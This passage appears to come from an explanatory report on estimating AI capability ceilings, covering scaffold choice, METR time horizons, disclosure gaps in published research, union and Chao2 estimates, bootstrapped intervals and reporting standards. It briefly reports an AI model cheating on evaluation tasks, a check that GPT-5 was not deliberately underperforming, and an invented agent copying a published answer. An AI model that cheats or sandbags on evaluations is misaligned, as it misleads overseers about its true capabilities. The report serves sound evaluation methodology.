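| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
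| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | | |

On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria than in Inspect. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the prompts and scaffold used in Vivaria suited these models slightly better. But o3's disadvantage in Inspect disappeared on the new suite, which shares many tasks with the old one. Changing the tasks had a larger effect for some models. With the new suite and software, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57 percent. METR attributes such changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

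The large and small gains are compatible because replacing a weak set-up with a competent agent loop can fix many spurious failures at once, while a switch between competent loops has fewer left to fix. The GAIA study and GPT-5.4's poor results in CORE-Agent showed that it is still risky to assume a scaffold is good enough because it is established.

The tie METR found is also only in overall horizons, and two scaffolds with the same horizon can solve different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved different tasks in two scaffolds on CORE-Bench. METR looked for tasks on which the companies' scaffolds did much worse than its own, but only to find technical faults. It could also use both scaffolds' results on each task to calculate their union, the set of tasks that at least one of them solved.

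### What does the headline score count?

The scores that developers and evaluators publish come from different numbers of attempts, and they combine them in different ways:

| Evaluation | Attempts per task | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier time horizons, mostly with one scaffold | About 8 | Average success, converted to a time horizon |
| METR's current time horizons, with a scaffold chosen on development tasks | 6 | Average success, converted to a time horizon |
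| Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified | 25 | Average success |
| CWE-bench, a security test of several leading models | 4 | Average success, and also tasks solved at least once |
| DeltaScience, with eleven pairings of a model and a scaffold | 5 | Average score, and also the best pairing's average on each task |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The figure of 25 comes from *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), which cites Opus 4.6's published score of 80.8 percent.

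Running more attempts makes an average more precise, but the average still doesn't measure the model's ceiling. Readers also need to know which measure a headline result uses, because the gap between two models can be wider on one measure than on the other, as it was on CWE-bench.

Even a well-measured average on benchmark tasks may be a poor guide to performance on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from models' general benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

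The benchmark-based figures in that comparison are extrapolations, not METR's own measurements of those models. But METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. So a ceiling measured on tidy, automatically scored tasks may be well above what the same user could get on messier ones.

### How much can outsiders check?

METR designed its 2024 guidelines so that a third party could review an evaluation. The reviewer would read the transcripts of the test runs and confirm that each failure had an explanation and belonged in a category that the evaluator was allowed to leave uncorrected. For unreleased models, the developer controls access to these transcripts.

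METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two ways METR gained assurance about its results when it evaluated GPT-5 before release. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning. This review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating, so the same review can check for both underestimates and overestimates of capability.

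Evaluators cannot always publish the evidence they are given. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but could redact anything that was not already public. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster.

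METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know which evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

### How far behind is published research?

Academic papers usually give readers much less information. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 18,574 that tested named models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They used a language model to extract information from the abstracts, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers they could get in machine-readable form.

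The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. On this scale, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is roughly 8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The median paper's lag grew by about 4 points a year, and GPT-4o was still the most common main model in papers from early 2026.

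The estimated gap depends heavily on when researchers ran their tests, and only 18.4 percent of the full texts gave a date. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, which gave an overall estimate of 10.45 points. Assuming no delay raised that estimate to 14.84, and assuming a year lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Published tests seem to lag behind the best models, but the overall estimate is much less certain than one would expect from the number of papers.

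The audit's findings on elicitation don't depend on those dates. These are the shares of full-text papers that disclosed each setting, counting only papers where it applied:

| Setting | Share that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether its reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Whether it had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

The last figure is 36 of 3,052 papers. The share rose from 0.6 percent of papers published in 2023 to 3.0 percent of those published in 2026. An estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

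Gringras and Salahshoor use SWE-bench Verified to illustrate how much an unreported set-up could affect a score. They start with Opus 4.6's score of 80.8 percent and apply nine downgrades, such as a weaker model, a simpler scaffold and no tools. Compounding the losses gives a score of 9.9 percent.

This nine-step calculation is much weaker evidence than running one model in two scaffolds. Only three of the steps come from measured results on the benchmark, and each of those also changes the model. The scaffolding step, for example, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other six are estimates from related experiments, and multiplying all nine assumes that the losses are independent. Gringras and Salahshoor present the result as an illustration and did not rerun any of the audited studies to see whether a stronger model or better elicitation would have changed the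 conclusions.

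## How would one compute and report the estimate?

An invented evaluation can show how the different estimates of a capability ceiling relate, since few published ones give enough detail to calculate them all. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 tasks with three methods: a prompt, an agent loop without tools, and an agent with tools. The model attempts each task once with each method. The evaluator then reads the transcripts for the tasks that only one method solved, and finds two where the tool-using agent had copied a published answer.

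| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 40 | 40 |
| Agent loop | 45 | 45 |
| Tool-using agent | 42 | 40 |
| Tasks that exactly one method solved | 27 | 25 |
| Tasks that exactly two methods solved | 14 | 14 |
| Tasks that all three methods solved | 24 | 24 |
| Oracle union | 65 | 63 |

The agent loop has the best single score, and the reviewed union solves 18 more tasks. The evaluator runs the loop twice more to see how much of that gain extra attempts alone would produce. Each of the three runs solves 45 tasks, and together they solve 58: 33 in every run, 11 in two runs and 14 in only one. Extra attempts could therefore account for 13 of the 18 tasks, and differences between the methods for the other 5.

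This split assumes all three methods cost the same per run. If the prompt costs a tenth as much as either agent, the union costs about as much as two runs of the loop. Two runs of the loop solve 53 tasks on average, so extra attempts would account for 8 tasks and differences between methods for 10.

A user who can't tell which attempt worked will reach neither 58 nor 63. Suppose a selector picks among the three methods' answers and gets 52 right, which gains 7 of the 18 tasks between the loop's 45 and 63. To remove the winner's curse from the loop's 45, the evaluator chooses the best method on a random half of the tasks and scores it on the other half. Suppose the score averages 43 percent over many such splits.

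The Chao2 formula for unseen tasks gives an estimate of about 78 tasks that the model could solve. Without the transcript review, it would have been about 82. Removing two false successes lowers the union by 2 but the estimate by 4.5, because the formula squares the number of tasks with a single success.

Even 78 is a poor forecast, because the evaluator picked these methods by hand. The formula suits the loop's three runs much better, and it estimates that further runs would raise their total from 58 to about 64.

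### What to settle before the test

The invented evaluator made some choices after seeing the results. A better plan would be:

1. Choose the three methods, set a spending limit that makes their runs cost the same, and write down how to combine the results.
2. Tune the methods on separate tasks, then freeze them.
3. Run every method three times on each of the 100 tasks, for 900 runs in all.
4. Review successes by the same rules for every method, including the repeat runs.
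5. Calculate every estimate with its uncertainty, and publish the results for each task.

Repeating only the loop would save money, but another method might gain more from extra attempts.

Repeating every method makes the union less dependent on one lucky or unlucky set of runs. If method m solved a task in cₘ of its r runs, the estimated chance that one run of each method includes a success is

1 − Πₘ (1 − cₘ/r)

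If the prompt solved a task in one of three runs, the loop in two and the tool-using agent in none, the estimated chance that at least one method solves it with one run each is 1 − ⅔ × ⅓ × 1, or 78 percent. The average of these chances over all tasks estimates the union of one run per method. Counting every task solved in any of the nine runs would give a higher figure, which the evaluator would have to compare with nine runs of the best method.

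Repeated runs are still needed when the sampling temperature is zero. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran ten reasoning strategies with GPT-4.1 Nano 30 times each on six benchmarks. When they tried some combinations of strategy and benchmark at a temperature of zero, scores varied between runs about as much as at 0.7. On HotpotQA, the leading strategy beat its nearest competitor in 77 percent of paired runs, so an evaluator who ran each strategy once would have had nearly a one in four chance of seeing the better one not score higher.

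The number of runs can vary by task. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends sampling until the interval around a score is as narrow as a width chosen in advance. The union formula works with unequal numbers of runs because it uses success rates, whereas a simple count of tasks solved at least once would favour whichever method had more attempts.

Setting aside separate tasks for tuning is harder on a small benchmark. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, draws on a protocol from the UK AI Security Institute. It suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score.

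With 100 tasks, that split would leave 20 to 30 for the final score. A score of 45 percent on 25 tasks has a 95 percent margin of error of about 20 points either way, which is too wide for most decisions. The document calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning tasks usually matters more. An evaluator with 100 good tasks could therefore write a few dozen more for tuning and keep all 100 for the final test.

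### How uncertain are the figures?

The evaluator can measure the uncertainty with a bootstrap over whole tasks. A program draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps each task's results from every method, every run and the selector together. It then recalculates all the estimates from that sample. After several thousand such samples, the middle 95 percent of the values for each estimate gives its interval.

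For the held-out estimate, the program has to choose the best method again in each draw. It also has to put all copies of a task in the same half, so that the same task can't help both to choose a method and to score it.

The loop's 45 percent success rate has a standard error of 4.4 points. Treating its 300 attempts as independent would give 2.9 points, which is too low. The three attempts at each task usually agree, so they provide less information than attempts at three different tasks. A single run would have a standard error of 5.0 points, so the two repeats made the average only slightly more precise. They are mainly useful for showing what extra attempts add.

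The right standard error also depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its publication AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. For a claim about exactly these 100 tasks, the standard error of the loop's average is 1.7 points, which reflects only random variation between runs. The figure of 4.4 also includes the uncertainty from which tasks were chosen for the benchmark. Safety decisions usually need the larger figure, because the tasks stand in for a wider range of dangerous work.

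Two estimates from the same tasks share much of their sampling error, so the difference between them is often more certain than their separate intervals would imply. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore recommends comparing results item by item and reporting an interval for the difference.

In the example, the union's 95 percent interval is about 54 to 72, and the best single run's is about 35 to 55. *Don't Pass@k* advises declaring a difference only when two intervals do not overlap, and these overlap slightly. But the union includes every task the single run solved, and the interval for the difference between them is about 10 to 26 tasks, well above zero.

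The 5 tasks credited to differences between methods are much less certain. Suppose the union includes 12 tasks that the three loop runs missed and lacks 7 that they solved. The interval for the difference then runs from about −3 to 13, so the evaluator can't rule out that three runs of the loop are just as good as one run of each method. If the same pattern continued, it would take nearly 300 tasks for the interval to exclude zero.

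The Chao2 estimate has a margin of about 18 points either way, almost twice the union's, even before any allowance for the hand-picked methods.

No interval of this kind can show that a model fails at every dangerous task. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, point out that random sampling can establish an average success rate without any assumptions about how the model works. But they prove that, for broad classes of models, no feasible number of tests can reliably distinguish a model that is perfect on a large family of tasks from one that makes a few errors, because all the errors may lie in untested tasks. Similarly, an evaluator who finds no successes at a dangerous task can't rule out successes in untested cases.

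### Separating difficulty, method and luck

Repeated runs of the loop show that about a third of the variance in its results comes from luck, since the same task can succeed in one run and fail in the next. The other two-thirds comes from some tasks being harder than others, and more runs cannot reduce that part.

A hierarchical model extends the split to several methods at once. It gives each task i and method m a chance of success p, where

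log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + aᵢ + bₘ + cᵢₘ

Here μ sets the overall level, aᵢ is how easy the task is, bₘ is how good the method is in general, and cᵢₘ is how well that method suits that task. Each run succeeds with probability p. For example, suppose μ = −0.2, the task is easy (a = 1.2), and the method is a loop with b = 0.2. If the loop suits the task neither well nor badly (c = 0), it solves the task 77 percent of the time. If it suits the task badly (c = −1.5), it solves it 43 percent of the time.

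The model treats the values of aᵢ as following one bell curve and those of cᵢₘ as following another, and uses all the tasks together to estimate how wide the curves are. If a method solved a task in three runs out of three, the model estimates its chance of success at somewhat below 100 percent, because a perfect record is often partly luck. This correction removes much of the inflation from picking the method with the best record on each task, so the fitted model can also estimate what a perfect router would score.

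The spread of cᵢₘ shows whether the methods have different strengths. If the spread is zero, the best method is at least as good as the others on every task, and running it three times will do at least as well as running three methods once each. But one run per method is not enough to separate cᵢₘ from luck.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted models of this type to 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They had few repeat runs, but many models shared scaffolds, so they could still see whether a scaffold tended to help with particular tasks. They estimated an 84 percent probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model.

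Their data could not separate luck from an advantage that one model has with one scaffold on one task. An evaluator estimating a single model's ceiling needs to identify such advantages, so data from other models cannot replace repeat runs.

Extra tasks can't make up for having few scaffolds either. Hardy and colleagues rated how reliably each benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculated that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the rating by at most 0.10, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Scores were also less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which matters when a safety threshold is a fixed score.

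Splitting the variance also helps predict what extra attempts would add. NIST describes two groups of questions, on each of which a set of models averaged about 83 percent. On word problems about small tables, results for the same question were fairly consistent, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about whether an argument is valid, results for the same question varied more, so repeated attempts would probably raise the score more on this group.

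CAISI tested hierarchical models on results from 22 language models and found that they gave more precise estimates than simpler methods did. That precision depends on the assumed bell curves, which can miss a few unusually hard tasks, just as a fitted Beta curve can. Three elicitation methods are also too few to infer much about a fourth. The evaluator should therefore report the plain counts as well.

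### What do reporting standards ask for?

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft guide, AI 800-2, for public comment in January 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recognises that chance affects both the model's answers and the choice of test items. It asks evaluators to qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each item, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

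The draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who use five runs per task, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and want reports to show how much each task's result varied between runs. An evaluator who followed this advice would have the data needed to fit a hierarchical model.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for assessing how clearly developers' model reports describe their chemical and biological evaluations. It does not assess how good the evaluations were. The table compares the checklist and the International Network's document with the plan for the invented evaluation.

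| Part of the plan | International Network | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made in advance | Approve the planned experiments before testing | State what would overturn the conclusions, and whether this was preregistered |
| Separate tuning tasks | Yes, with a record of settings tried and discarded | No item |
| Several runs | Yes | State how many |
| Way of combining runs | State it, for example pass@k or the mean | Give representative figures, such as the mean and maximum |
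| Uncertainty | Yes | Yes |
| Equal cost when comparing methods | No rule | No item |
| Tasks that each method solved | Keep full logs | No item, but give results for alternative test conditions |

Neither standard requires a report to publish which tasks each method solved, so a report could meet both and still leave readers unable to calculate the union. Neither requires a comparison with the same number of attempts by one method. The word "maximum" is also ambiguous, since in the example it could mean the 45 tasks solved in the best run or the 63 solved at least once.

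McCaslin and colleagues ask for a prediction of the model's performance in the near future, which the invented plan lacks. If a detail could help an attacker, they allow the developer to leave it out, show it to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. For the union, a developer could publish a grid of successes and failures with numbered tasks and no descriptions. Readers could then recalculate most of the estimates without learning what the dangerous tasks were.

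Scaffolds can also fall outside a standard. The International Network excludes agent evaluations from its formal scope, although it expects many of its practices to apply to them. The NIST draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) defines a model as only its architecture and parameters. It leaves documenting whole AI systems to future work because the practices for doing so are less mature.

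### A model results table

A report on the invented evaluation could begin with the exact model version, the three methods, the cost limit per run, the number of runs and the two successes that the review removed. The main results then fit in six lines. The intervals are approximate and describe performance on similar tasks.

| Estimate | Tasks solved, of 100 | 95% interval | What a user would need |
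|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method, scored on held-out tasks | 43 | 33 to 53 | One run |
| Selector's choice among the three methods | 52 | 42 to 62 | Three runs and the selector |
| At least one success in three runs of the agent loop | 58 | 48 to 68 | Three runs and a checker |
| At least one success with the three methods | 63 (65 before review) | 54 to 72 | Three runs and a checker |
| Lead of the three methods over three runs of the loop | 5 | −3 to 13 | Does not apply |
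| Chao2 extrapolation, for hand-picked methods | 78 (82 before review) | 60 to 96 | An unknown number of further methods and a checker |
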